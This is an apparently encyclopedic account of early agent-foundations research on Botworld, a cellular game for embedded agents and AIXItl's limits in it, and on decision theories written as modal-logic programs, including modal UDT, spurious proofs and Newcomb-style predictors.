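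A robot's computer is a register machine, which moves data between numbered storage slots called registers. Register 0 holds the program, register 1 holds what the robot observes, and register 2 holds its next command. All data, including numbers, lists, commands and programs, are stored as "constrees". A constree is either the empty value Nil or a pair of smaller constrees. The constree language has only four instructions. One empties a register, one joins the contents of two registers into a pair, one splits a pair into two registers, and one copies a register if another register is empty.

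The machine deletes each instruction from register 0 as it carries it out. To repeat anything, a program has to copy the instructions back from another register, so even a simple loop requires the program to rewrite itself. If a program tries to split an empty register, or to put too much into a small one, the machine wipes the robot's whole memory. The robot then stands idle for the rest of the game, unless another robot dismantles it and builds a new one from the parts.

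Version 1.1 of the code divides each step into two phases. In the environment phase, Botworld reads every robot's command, empties the register that held it, settles any conflicts and updates the squares. In the computation phase, it writes a record of what happened into each remaining robot's input register and runs the robot's program for as many instructions as its processor allows. The record covers the other robots in the square, their actions and what they are carrying, but not their memories. The command the program writes takes effect in the next step, so a player has to choose the robot's first command before the game begins.

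Players are distinct from robots in Botworld. A player usually programs one robot at the start, which may go on to build others or get destroyed. When the game ends, the player's score is the total value of everything that robots in the player's home square are carrying, no matter who built the robots. Items on the ground don't count.

In Botworld, a robot's memory is part of the world. Other robots can read it, the robot's builder decides its initial contents, and destruction erases it. The mechanism that executes the instructions is outside the world. No robot can slow down another's processor or make it miscalculate, and no robot can edit the memory of an intact robot except by doing things that appear in that robot's observations. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that this leaves Botworld with a Cartesian boundary, but they thought the important thing was that other robots could break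 it. Botworld also leaves out the heat that real computers give off, which can flip bits in memory. Soares and Fallenstein tried to keep the rules simple enough that someone could implement Botworld inside the Game of Life, where a robot would be a large pattern of ordinary cells.

### What it was for

According to MIRI's announcement, one of Botworld's main benefits is concreteness. Existing theories of agents without a Cartesian boundary were abstract, and a game in a fully specified world could help explain to others where one of those theories fails.

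The report's own example starts with a robot that takes any action it can prove will earn at least a certain amount. Behind a Cartesian boundary, if this robot can prove that some other program would have earned that amount in its place, it is guaranteed to be able to earn the same amount by doing what that program would have done. The example then adds a second robot that reads the first one's memory and rewards it only if it finds the program "do nothing ever". The first robot can also do nothing forever, but it gets no reward because it is running a different program. The guarantee fails because the reward depends on how the robot arrived at its action.

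The report's other games ranged from packing problems to a version of the Parfit's hitchhiker dilemma. In the Botworld version, a robot drops something valuable only if it has simulated your robot and concluded that your robot will hand over something less valuable in return.

Many readers wanted to know what they were supposed to do with Botworld. Soares answered in *Exploring Botworld* that most of them didn't need to do anything. Unless they studied formal theories of agents, they only needed to know roughly what it was so they could follow future posts, a few of which were "in the pipeline". They were welcome to play with it, but he and Fallenstein had no plans to make it "more than an explanatory tool".

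Version 1.1 included four games. One is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two robots, each of which starts in its own player's home square with an item worth $1 to that player and $2 to the other. A robot's only decision is whether to walk into the other player's square, which amounts to cooperating. The dollar payoffs match those Soares and Fallenstein use elsewhere. But the game lasts a single step and each robot's first command is fixed before the start, so neither robot can inspect the other, and the game is, despite its setting, the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma rather than the open-source one.

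The Stag Hunt makes better use of the rules. Two players' robots can each attack one target before time runs out. A hare has no shield and carries a low-value item. The stag carries two valuable items, one for each player. It has one shield, so the robots can bring it down only by attacking in the same step, and a robot that attacks it alone gets nothing.

*Exploring Botworld* left the other two, a Precommitment game and a Self-destruction game, for later posts. The Precommitment game became the main example of what Botworld could show.

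### Five steps to win $100

The game has two squares and two robots. You write the program for Rob, who starts in the left square, your home, with cargo worth $1. Omega starts in the right square with cargo worth $100 and enough shields that Rob cannot destroy it in time. Your score is the value of the cargo that robots in the left square are carrying after five steps.

Omega will trade its $100 for Rob's $1 if it can be sure that Rob will go through with the trade. To find out, it inspects Rob's first eight registers, numbered 0 to 7, for a particular arrangement that makes Rob's next move obvious. It doesn't simulate Rob, because Rob's program might be enormous.

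| Register | What Omega must find |
|---|---|
| 3 | Nil |
| 4 | The command to drop the first item in the inventory |
| 5 | A wait loop that leads to register 6 |
| 6 | A short program that copies the command from register 4 into the output register, then runs register 7 |
| 7 | A second wait loop, which may lead to anything |

A wait loop is code that does nothing until the output register is empty. Botworld empties that register at the start of every step, so the loop makes the robot wait until the next step. A robot with these registers will clearly drop its cargo on its next turn and do nothing else before then. Omega's test rejects many robots that would have kept the bargain, but it never accepts one that would break it.

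The winning play takes all five steps:

| Step | Rob | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves right, then arranges its first eight registers | Waits |
| 2 | Waits | Inspects Rob and finds the required arrangement |
| 3 | Drops the $1, then loads a new program | Drops the $100 |
| 4 | Lifts the $100 | Lifts the $1 |
| 5 | Moves left, and you score $100 | |

Soares included a small program that does exactly this, and anyone with Haskell installed can watch it beat Omega twice in a row.

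He then asked what would happen if Rob ran AIXItl, the computable version of Hutter's ideal agent. He had already sketched a similar game in the discussion of Botworld's release, and a reader had objected that AIXI is a learner and could hardly be expected to succeed in a game it plays only once. The Precommitment game therefore repeats any number of times, with Rob's memory carrying over between rounds. AIXItl reads observations from Rob's input register and writes commands to Rob's output register. Its reward is the value of the cargo in the left square if it ends the game there, and zero otherwise.

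AIXItl could learn to give the same commands as the winning program, in the same order, but it would still not get the $100. When Omega inspects Rob in step 2, it finds AIXItl's code where the wait loop should be and keeps its cargo. AIXItl's computations do change the other registers, but it chooses only the contents of the output register, and it runs the same program in every step. Neither more training nor a larger t or l would help. Soares argued that even the full, uncomputable AIXI, if it could somehow run inside Rob, could do no better than stay at home with its $1.

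Nobody ran this contest, and nobody could have, because AIXItl would take far too long to run. People can instead run a short, fixed program against Omega. The argument that AIXItl loses follows from its definition and would be just as strong without the Haskell code. The code does confirm that a simple robot can carry out Omega's test and that five steps are enough, so the game is possible.

Soares concluded only that AIXItl loses its claim to be the best agent within its limits once it is part of the world. He did not deny that AIXItl would be extremely powerful if somebody could build it, and he agreed that an AIXItl outside Botworld could write a winning program for Rob. A commenter pointed out that the original claim was narrower than Soares had suggested, because AIXItl is superior only to those bounded programs that some formal system can prove to perform well.

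### An agent that gives off heat

Omega's demands are very specific, and Soares conceded that such games seem unrealistic. He therefore described a second game, HeatingUp, in which nobody reads anybody's code. Rob can cooperate or exploit, and Omega can cooperate or defect. The payoffs are as follows, with Rob's first:

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rob cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
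| **Rob exploits** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Rob needs a long computation to work out how to exploit Omega, and long computations heat his hardware. Omega can measure his temperature, and it defects if and only if he heats up. Rob would do best to stop thinking for a while and take his 2 points. AIXItl cannot do that, because it goes through a vast number of programs before every action, so it heats up and gets 1 point.

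HeatingUp is closer to real life than the Precommitment game, but it is only a story. Making it a Botworld game would have required new rules, because Botworld has no temperature. One reader suggested that Rob had another way out: he could run heavy computations in every round and still cooperate most of the time. Omega would then learn nothing from his temperature and might do better by ignoring it. Soares replied that this Omega visibly follows a fixed rule, and that an ideal agent ought to be able to win against it. He accepted that other strategies might work against an Omega that had not committed itself.

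### What the objectors said

Several readers thought the problem was in how Soares had connected AIXItl to the robot, not in AIXItl itself. One of them argued that AIXItl is a piece of mathematics that produces a string of symbols, and that anyone who puts it in a robot has to decide what the symbols do. No program can make a robot turn right if the robot has no way to do so. Soares had connected the symbols to the output register, but he could have connected them to all the registers, and Rob could then have rewritten himself.

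Soares had considered this. An AIXItl that can overwrite its own program may no longer be AIXItl after the first step, and Hutter's proofs assume that it always remains AIXItl. Hutter proved, for example, that its model of the environment improves as it gathers data, but there is no reason to think that its replacement would have such a model. Alex Mennen, who had organised the Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, expected it to replace itself almost at once with something useless, because it would start with no information about what its registers did. The reader who had complained about the wiring agreed that the robot would probably kill itself while experimenting.

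Another commenter proposed a way around this danger. The robot would run a "virtual" AIXItl, which takes the state of the whole machine as its observation and produces a complete new program as its action. Before running the new program, the robot would save a backup of itself in spare registers. The new program would have to be in a language in which every program eventually stops, it would have no access to the backup, and its last instruction would always be to restore the backup. AIXItl would then interact with the robot as an ordinary agent does with its environment, by sending it programs and observing the results.

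This proposal seems to refute the claim that a machine running AIXItl can never pass Omega's test. Omega checks only the first eight registers, and Soares's rules let a robot use the rest for anything, so they could hold the backup. The commenter admitted that the virtual AIXItl still would not understand that it could die, and that a stricter Omega could require the backup's registers to be empty. Soares had already said in his post that some variant might learn to win, though he didn't know how to build one. Elsewhere in the discussion he said that such a variant could probably be made useful, but he considered this a backwards way to study self-modification when one could start from a model designed for the purpose.

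Mennen also questioned the comparison between AIXItl and the program that wins. He argued that the program had an advantage because somebody who knew the rules wrote it, whereas AIXItl has to discover them, and that this had nothing to do with Cartesian boundaries. In his view, an agent that starts without that knowledge could win only if rewriting itself were difficult enough that it wouldn't do so by accident before it had learned what it was doing. Soares had already conceded most of this in his post, where he described the small program as a fixed strategy and "hardly a rational agent", and asked for a general learner that could find the strategy itself.

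But Soares did not produce such a learner, so the idea that an intelligent agent should be able to win rests on intuition. He supported it by noting that Rob could read Omega's code. It is hard to see how Rob would do this under the April rules, since shields also block inspections and Omega has enough shields to last the whole game. Rob would have to work out Omega's test by trial and error, and a learner is unlikely to find the right arrangement of eight registers by chance.

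### Can AIXI learn that it has a body?

The longest argument was over the Botworld announcement's claim that an agent with a Cartesian boundary would be unable to understand that the environment could interfere with its computations. One reader found this hard to believe. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable world, and some of those worlds contain a robot that behaves very much like AIXI, with a camera for its observations and a motor for its actions. If AIXI is in such a robot, these hypotheses will predict its observations better than others and come to dominate. People learn that they have bodies and can die, and the reader argued that if Solomonoff's method of prediction could never learn this, human learning would have to be uncomputable.

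The reply turns on how AIXI plans. It chooses its next action a₁ by calculating

max over a₁, sum over e₁, max over a₂, sum over e₂, … of (total reward) × P(e₁e₂… | a₁a₂…)

where each e is what the agent perceives after the corresponding action. The formula adds up all the possible perceptions, weighted by how likely they are. It does not do the same for the agent's later actions. It takes the maximum each time, which amounts to assuming that the same agent will still be there and still choosing the best action. Nothing in the formula allows for a different program choosing a₂.

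Another reader suggested that AIXI's hypotheses could supply what was missing. Some of them describe worlds that are affected by AIXI's output only until a certain moment, and by the output of a "successor" after that. Mennen objected that the successor could at best approximate AIXI, because AIXI is uncomputable and its hypotheses are computable. Mennen also pointed out that the evidence for such a hypothesis would arrive only after the change, when AIXI had already made its decision.

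Soares said he was not claiming that Solomonoff's method could never learn such facts. An agent inside a computable world cannot model that world perfectly, but it can approximate it very well. He thought AIXItl might well notice that the contents of its memory chips matched its reasoning. It still would not "pay a penny" to protect those chips from a cosmic ray, because it assumes it will keep reasoning as before whatever happens to them.

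This persuaded the reader who had started the argument. However well AIXI simulates its own body, it uses the simulation for only one step at a time. It simulates the world up to the signal that reaches the body's sensors, then inserts an action it has chosen instead of letting the simulated circuits determine the action. The reader said he had found the Cartesian boundary and thanked Soares for his patience. He later reread the definition of AIXI and became unsure again.

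The two sides had mostly been discussing different abilities. An agent can learn that a certain machine has a camera and a motor but still fail to treat the machine's circuits as the cause of its own future decisions. Soares's argument depends only on that failure. His announcement was worded less carefully, and the objection to that wording was fair.

### Versions of AIXI that live in their worlds

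The mismatch that Mennen pointed out, between an uncomputable agent and its computable hypotheses, also affects what AIXI can learn. A learner has much better guarantees if the true world is among its hypotheses. AIXI's hypotheses are all easier to compute than AIXI is, so none of them describes a world that contains an AIXI. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, review the attempts to repair this and add one of their own.

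In 2015, MIRI researchers found one repair using a device called a reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions about what a program will probably output, even when that program consults the same oracle. It may answer at random when any definite answer would make itself false. If AIXI's hypotheses can use the oracle too, they become as hard to compute as AIXI and can include a world that contains the agent. Later work showed that a computer can approximate a suitable oracle increasingly well over time. Wyeth and Hutter call this version of AIXI excellent and "perhaps underappreciated". But they consider it seriously limited because it still assumes unlimited computing power, which leaves it unclear how it would treat the chance to improve itself.

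Self-AIXI, from 2023, is uncertain about its own behaviour as well as its environment, and has a range of hypotheses about what policy it is following. It looks only one step ahead, choosing the action that seems most valuable given how it expects to act afterwards. Its guarantees hold only if these hypotheses include an optimal policy, and reflective oracles can provide a set that does. Self-AIXI also assumes that the agent and the environment are independent before they interact.

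Wyeth and Hutter's own agent, joint AIXI, is the most obvious repair. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside and predicts only its perceptions. Joint AIXI combines actions and perceptions into one sequence and uses Solomonoff's method to predict all of it, so the same laws must explain both. People had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail.

Suppose that joint AIXI has the history h and is considering action a. Each hypothesis ν about the whole sequence then gets a weight proportional to

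w(ν) · ν(h, a)

where w(ν) is its weight at the outset and ν(h, a) is the probability it gave to the history followed by that action. A hypothesis that expected the agent to take action a gains weight when the agent considers a. The action therefore counts as evidence about what kind of world the agent is in, which makes this a form of evidential decision theory.

Joint AIXI's predictions can fail even in a very simple world, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and receives that number as its reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of choices, which no computer program could generate, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on the right answer. The probability it gives to the whole series of correct rewards shrinks to zero, whereas ordinary AIXI's stays above some fixed positive number.

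The probabilities that Solomonoff's method gives to the next symbol add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers never produce another symbol. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if joint AIXI rescales these probabilities to add up to exactly 1, its predictions become correct in the long run in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, whatever actions the agent takes. They think this result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but they have not settled the question.

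Whether joint AIXI would behave well remains open. The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions, but joint AIXI would pick its own and might never produce the sequence the result depends on. Wyeth and Hutter also mention a hybrid that first turns each hypothesis into an environment and then mixes the environments. The hybrid seems to give some weight to both causal and evidential reasoning, but it evaluates hypotheses only by how well they predict perceptions.

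Reflective AIXI, Self-AIXI and joint AIXI would not win the Precommitment game either. They can all have better beliefs about themselves than AIXI does, but each still acts by choosing an output, and winning requires an agent to change its own program. If Soares had connected any of them to Rob's output register alone, Omega would have found the wrong program and kept its $100.

Soares had pointed to a different kind of model for that purpose, the space-time embedded intelligence of Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent is only a set of bits in the computation that runs the world. Soares and Fallenstein had worked on a variant of it. Wyeth and Hutter agree that its most extreme form seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little about the agent.

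### What became of Botworld

Early readers compared Botworld to Core War, an old programming game in which short programs try to crash each other inside a shared memory, and one urged MIRI to hold a contest with prizes. Another reader doubted that Botworld could show agents profiting from analysing each other, because neither theorem proving nor complex planning seemed feasible on such primitive machines. Soares replied by quoting a passage from the report that allows a game's designer to replace constree with something easier to use. The passage notes that many robots would need to reason about the laws of Botworld, and that expressing those laws in constree is "no trivial task". The same reader joked that the next version would accept programs written in Coq, a proof assistant. MIRI later built a version of Botworld in a different proof assistant, HOL.

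There is little sign that anyone else built on the Haskell program. The instructions in MIRI's public Botworld repository cover installation and one sample game. At least one person copied the repository to another account, but that copy has no published releases. A later reader commented on the original announcement that Botworld had seemed very promising and asked whether there had been any follow-ups or forks.

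The idea of a test world for embedded agents came up again in *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents*, a proposal written after MIRI's work on embedded agency. It calls Botworld "useful but pretty complex" and proposes something closer to Core War. The proposed world is a ring of memory slots. An agent is a pointer that moves around the ring and executes the instructions it finds, so the agent's program, its surroundings and the money it is trying to collect are all in the same memory. Every agent would face a range of dilemmas, including Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and would have to work out from the contents of memory which one it was in. The proposal suggests keeping some of the dilemmas secret so that nobody could win with a program written for one game, which would have answered Mennen's complaint about the Precommitment game.

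The plan runs into difficulty with the predictor, Omega, which has to find the agent in memory, copy it, isolate the copy and run it without letting it escape, loop forever or take the money. The proposal concedes that it has no safe way to do this and suggests that the predictor might have to sit outside the world. The sample agent for Newcomb's problem has similar gaps. It is supposed to find Omega's program in memory, "somehow analyze it", and infer that taking one box pays better. A reader also objected that if agents compete to collect money, the rules must specify which part of memory counts as the agent, which restores a boundary the design was meant to remove.

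Botworld had avoided most of these problems by giving robots fixed bodies and having Omega check eight registers instead of predicting anything. The later proposal's simpler physics would have made the world easier to program but left more for the agents to work out, and nobody knew how to write agents that could do it.

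## Decision theories written as modal-logic programs, 2014–2016

Botworld had exact laws, but nobody could write a general decision theory for its robots to run. Provability logic gave researchers a way to write one and calculate what it would do. The modal agents of 2013 had played the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. In late 2014, Vladimir Slepnev, Benja Fallenstein, Patrick LaVictoire and others began giving such agents decision problems with no opponent, in which formulas describe the whole world, including any predictor. They posted most of their results on MIRI's Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum.

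### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may take either a $5 note or a $10 note. The world program U runs the agent's program A and pays out whatever A returns:

```
def U():
    return A()
```

The agent has the source code of both programs. It can't run U to find out what it returns, because U would run the agent, which would run U again, and so on forever. So it looks for proofs about what follows from each choice, and takes the note with the better result.

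This sounds safe, but consider the following statement, S:

(A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0)

Suppose the agent first queries an oracle about whether Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves S. If it does, the agent takes $5. If not, the agent queries the oracle about other statements of the same kind.

1. Assume that PA proves S.
2. The agent then takes $5, because its code tells it to. So A = 5.
3. U returns whatever A returns, so U = 5, and the first half of S is true.
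4. A is not 10. An "if … then" statement with a false "if" part is true, so the second half of S is true as well.
5. Steps 1 to 4 use only the source code of the two programs, so PA proves □S → S.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
7. The agent takes $5.

S is true and has a valid proof. Because the agent never takes $10, any statement of the form "if the agent takes $10, then X" is true. Such a proof is called spurious because it shows that an action leads to a bad result only in the sense that the agent does not take that action.

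The outcome depends on the order of the search. If the agent had first tried to prove "A = 5 → U = 5 and A = 10 → U = 10", which follows directly from U's code, it would have taken $10. One forum commenter noted that every proof search has some order, and that people who build theorem provers don't usually expect this order to affect which theorems are true.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a later forum post, objects to step 2. Even if a proof of S exists, the agent's search might find a different proof first. Step 2 holds if the agent searches only for S, but then the agent can only take $5 or run forever, which is hardly a choice. The agent described above also considers other statements, so the complaint about choosing doesn't apply to it. The point about search order is correct, so the argument shows how a reasonable-looking design can fail, not that every agent that relies on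 proofs will fail.

One solution is to hide the agent's source code from the part of the agent that does the proving, so that step 5 no longer works. A commenter who described this solution in the discussion of *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* noticed that it brings back a Cartesian boundary between the decision process and everything else.

### Supposing that a program does what it does not do

The agent goes wrong because it has no good way to suppose that it takes $10 when it will take $5. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein argued that the standard decision theories have the same problem. Evidential decision theory can't evaluate an action that a deterministic agent certainly won't take, because it would have to condition on an event with probability zero. Adding a little randomness doesn't help much. Suppose an agent would take the best action only if cosmic rays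 had damaged it. Taking that action would then be evidence of damage, and the agent might reject it for that reason.

An agent using causal decision theory fails in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, because it assigns a fixed probability p to the copy's cooperation. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the agent defects. But this calculation includes impossible cases in which two identical programs act differently.

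Soares and Fallenstein showed that a causal decision theorist able to rewrite itself would only partly repair its own decision theory. If it expects to be copied tomorrow, it will rewrite itself today to cooperate with the copy. It does not repair itself in a variant of their story about the researcher with a computer virus. In this variant, the researcher already has the agent's original source code, and the agent can rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. If it committed itself to refusing his demand, he would predict this from the original code and leave it alone. But the agent treats his prediction as independent of its present choice, since nothing it does now can cause the prediction to change. It therefore declines to rewrite itself, and under some descriptions of the problem it would pay $49 million to avoid the improvement.

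Soares and Fallenstein preferred updateless decision theory (UDT), but it still lacked a way to work out logical counterfactuals. Their paper *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* first considered drawing a diagram of the world in which the agent's algorithm has its own node. This would require recognising the same algorithm when it is written in another programming language, and deciding how a change to one algorithm affects others that are only similar to it. Nobody had a rule for either task. Searching for proofs seemed to avoid both, because a proof about what the world program returns would account for the algorithm's effects wherever it appeared.

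### Modal UDT

Slepnev restated proof-based UDT in provability logic. Modal UDT receives a description of its world, a ranked list of outcomes and a list of actions, and follows this procedure:

```
for each outcome, from best to worst:
    for each action, in a fixed order:
        if PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome":
            take this action and stop
take the default action
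```

In the five-and-ten problem, the best outcome is $10. Suppose the agent considers the $5 note first. PA could prove "if A = 5, then U = 10" only if it also proved that the agent does not take $5. But the agent would take $5 if it found a proof of the first statement, which would make the second false. Assuming that PA proves only true statements, there is no such proof. The agent then considers the $10 note, finds the easy proof that taking it yields $10, and takes it, so it never checks whether some action yields nothing.

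Modal UDT looks for proofs about the best outcome first, which protects it from spurious proofs in general. If PA proved that the agent does not take some action, it would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, because anything follows from a false assumption. The agent would then take either that action, contradicting the proof, or another action that provably leads to the best outcome. So spurious proofs either don't exist or do no harm. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, the agent finds no proof that either action earns 3 points, then finds a proof that cooperating earns 2, and cooperates.

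This protection covers only the agent's own decisions. Soares and Fallenstein gave the example of a program that always chooses Low, in a world where High yields 3, Medium yields 2 and Low yields 1. Suppose someone uses the UDT procedure to find that program's best action, and the procedure checks Medium before High. PA proves that the program does not choose Medium, so it also proves that choosing Medium would yield 3, and the procedure wrongly returns Medium.

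Earlier versions of proof-based UDT, from 2011, guarded against spurious proofs with an explicit rule that if the agent finds a proof that it won't take an action, it takes that action. MIRI's researchers called this "playing chicken with the universe". A technical report by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, which MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced, proved that for a class of simple agents that know their own search order, only this strategy guarantees optimal behaviour. A more general argument soon made the report obsolete. Suppose an agent always does something else when it finds a proof that it won't take action a. PA can then prove that if "the agent doesn't take a" is provable, the agent doesn't take a. By Löb's theorem, the agent never takes a, even in worlds where a has very high utility.

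### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that uses proofs

In February 2015, Fallenstein and Soares added modal UDT to the Haskell program that Bárász and Herreshoff had written for matches between modal agents. They tried it on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if PA proves that the agent will take only that box. According to the program, modal UDT just takes its default action.

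The table below shows a hand check of this, using the numbered worlds introduced earlier for matches. "Provable" means true at all lower-numbered worlds, and the last column gives the real result. The check assumes that the agent considers taking one box before taking both.

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Is the million in box B?** | yes | yes | no | no | no |
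| **What the agent takes** | one box | both | both | one box | its default |
| **What it gets** | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 or $0 |

Everything is provable at world 0, so the agent acts on the first statement it considers, "if I take one box, I get $1,001,000". That statement is false at world 0. At world 1, the agent acts on "if I take both, I get $1,001,000", which is true at world 0 only because the agent does not take both there. This statement is still true at world 1 but false at world 2. At world 3, the agent acts on "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000", which is false there because box B is now empty. By world 4, every statement on its list has been false at some earlier world, so the agent takes its default action.

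The predictor rewards an agent only if PA can prove that the agent takes one box. An agent that always takes one box gets $1,000,000, because PA easily proves what it will do. PA cannot prove that modal UDT will take one box, so modal UDT gets $1,000 if its default is to take both boxes and nothing if its default is to take one. If it considers two-boxing first, the same method shows that it takes one empty box whatever its default is. This is a poor result, because UDT was supposed to be good at Newcomb's problem.

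### When modal UDT is optimal

Fallenstein had already proved, in November 2014, that modal UDT does well when nothing in the world predicts it. The theorem applies to "provably extensional" problems with finitely many actions and outcomes. A problem is provably extensional if provability logic proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. This formalizes the idea that a fair problem rewards agents for what they do, not how they decide.

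For every such problem, there is a true statement φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome available to any agent if it searches for proofs in PA + φ instead of PA. One such φ is a list of the outcomes that the actions actually lead to. With this list as an axiom, the agent can prove that the best action leads to the best outcome. If it finds a different proof first, it acts on that one, and the outcome is just as good because PA + φ proves only true statements.

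An agent that needs such a list has been given most of the answer in advance. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Fallenstein's follow-up, makes the setup somewhat less artificial. Paul Christiano had suggested comparing modal UDT with a rival decision theory, also written as modal formulas. On any provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as the rival if modal UDT's proof system can prove what the rival does and the outcome the rival gets. Fallenstein and Herreshoff then found that a strong enough consistency axiom can replace the special axiom for each problem, because it excludes the early worlds, where the answers have not yet settled. How strong the axiom must be still depends on the problem.

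No single version of modal UDT is optimal on every extensional problem. A LessWrong user called drnickbone had described a way to construct an "evil" problem for any decision theory T, and Fallenstein turned it into a theorem. The problem computes the action T would take in it and compares this with the agent's action. If they match, the agent gets the second-best outcome, and otherwise it gets the best. T therefore gets the second-best outcome, while a trivial agent that always takes a different action gets the best.

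The problem is extensional, because every agent that takes the same action as T gets the same outcome, even though it seems designed to punish T for its code. The formal definition of fairness is therefore weaker than it sounds. A version of modal UDT with stronger axioms can solve the evil problem made for a weaker version, but it has its own evil problem.

One commenter doubted that such problems reveal any lack of wisdom in T, because a rival can do better only by working out what T will do, which takes more computation than T uses. It's no surprise that an agent that computes for longer sometimes wins, and T could do equally well if it were told what the rival had decided. *Third-person counterfactuals* points to another mismatch. Modal UDT considers what would happen if it chose differently, but the optimality theorem is about whether a different agent would have done better. On T's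 evil problem, a different agent does better, but if T's own output had been different, the prediction would have changed too and T would still have got the second-best outcome.

### Predictors

The optimality theorem doesn't cover Newcomb's problem with a proof-based predictor, because the outcome depends on both the agent's action and what PA can prove about the agent. LaVictoire, working with Herreshoff, showed that no similar theorem can hold for such problems in general. His example has two worlds and two actions, a and b. The agent gets the good outcome in the first world if and only if PA proves that it takes a, and in the second if and only if PA proves that it takes b. Always taking a wins in the first world and always taking b wins in the second, but no modal decision theory wins in both.

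A modal decision theory's action depends on the problem it faces only through what is provable. At world 0 everything is provable, so it must take the same action there in both problems. If that action is a, PA cannot prove that the agent takes b, because a provable statement has to be true at every world. The agent then loses in the problem that rewards b, even if it chooses b at every later world.

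Fallenstein found a more troubling case, a variation on the five-and-ten problem. Action 2 always gives the middle outcome. Action 1 gives the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it gives the worst. An agent that always takes action 1 gets the best outcome, but modal UDT takes action 2. It takes action 1 only at world 0, where it is "provable" that it doesn't, so action 1 leads to the worst outcome there. The agent therefore concludes that action 1 always leads to the worst outcome. It has no warning of the error, because it can prove exactly one outcome for each action.

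The agent-simulates-predictor problem is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out what the predictor has done before choosing. Whatever the agent finds, taking both boxes seems to gain it another $1,000, so it takes both. A weak predictor may be able to predict this without simulating the agent in full, and it then leaves box B empty, so the agent does worse than if it had not worked out the predictor's move first.

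Modal logic does not represent running time, so researchers used the strength of a proof system as a substitute for computing power. If modal UDT searches for proofs in PA+1 while the predictor still uses PA, the calculation in the table above starts one world later but still ends with the agent taking its default action.

A stronger predictor doesn't solve the problem either. *PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers an "escalating" agent that moves to a stronger system after each failed search, so it can use the fact that the earlier searches failed. LaVictoire had conjectured that a predictor with a system stronger than any the agent uses would always predict the agent correctly, and that the agent would do well in such worlds. Both parts are false. The counterexample to the second part closely resembles Fallenstein's problem. The agent gets 5 for one action, and for the other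 it gets 10, or 0 if the predictor proves that the agent won't take that action. The escalating agent gets 5, while an agent that always takes the risky action gets 10.

### Chicken and other games

The same difficulty appears in games between two programs. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each most wants to keep driving straight while the other swerves, but if neither swerves, both die. *Modal Chicken*, a forum post by a newcomer to the subject, defines four modal agents for this game.

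| Agent | Rule |
|---|---|
| SwerveBot | Always swerves |
| NerveBot | Never swerves |
| CarefulBot | Drives straight only if it can prove that its opponent swerves |
| AstuteBot | Drives straight only if it can prove that its opponent would foresee this and swerve |

CarefulBot drives straight against SwerveBot and swerves against NerveBot, which is the best response in both cases. Two CarefulBots both swerve, because neither can prove that the other will swerve. But CarefulBot's best response to NerveBot also makes it easy to exploit. NerveBot does no reasoning and gets its best outcome against CarefulBot, although two NerveBots would crash.

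AstuteBot is meant to get NerveBot's advantage without the crash. According to the post, it drives straight against CarefulBot, which swerves, and two AstuteBots both swerve. The newcomer compared CarefulBot and AstuteBot to the two parties in the agent-simulates-predictor problem, but added that this might all be nonsense. CarefulBot's results are easy to confirm with the method of worlds. AstuteBot's depend on a more delicate formula, and nobody seems to have checked them. But NerveBot alone shows that an agent that takes its opponent's move as given and responds sensibly will lose to one that has visibly committed itself.

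In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. A modal agent's choice eventually stops changing from world to world, so an opponent can wait long enough and then play the winning reply. Even if one player picks a modal agent at random, the other has a modal agent that wins almost every time, so the game has no equilibrium. Equilibria exist if the agents themselves can randomise.

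Bargaining is harder, because there may be several outcomes that both players prefer to fighting. Suppose exploiting a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns 10 points instead of 3. Two PrudentBots still get 2 points each, but both players would average 5 if each exploited the other in half of their games. Modal agents can do this if each player chooses at random among agents that recognise one another, and the pairing determines who exploits whom. An equilibrium of this kind exists, but any equilibrium that gives a player more than 2 points on average requires agents of unlimited rank, which test their opponents against ever longer chains of simpler agents. Modal agents can't solve the problem of three pirates dividing ten coins by majority vote, because two of the pirates can always do better by agreeing to rob the third.

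### What the researchers proved and what they ran

The five-and-ten argument, the optimality theorems, the evil problems and the results about Chicken were all worked out by hand. The Newcomb result is the clearest case of one that came from running code. Fallenstein and Soares thought they had already proved something different on a whiteboard. When the program's output contradicted their proof, they rechecked it, found a mistake, and then proved by hand that the output was right. The later proof matters because they had written the program quickly and offered no guarantee that it was correct.

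A commenter on *A closer look at modal bargaining agents* suggested a version of modal UDT for bargaining but had not yet tried it in the program. In *Algorithmic formalization of FDT*, someone later asked for a program that could take any decision problem and return the answer given by functional decision theory, a relative of UDT. One reply pointed to the Haskell code. This is only a partial answer, because a person must first translate the problem into modal formulas, and how to represent the predictor is often the point in dispute.

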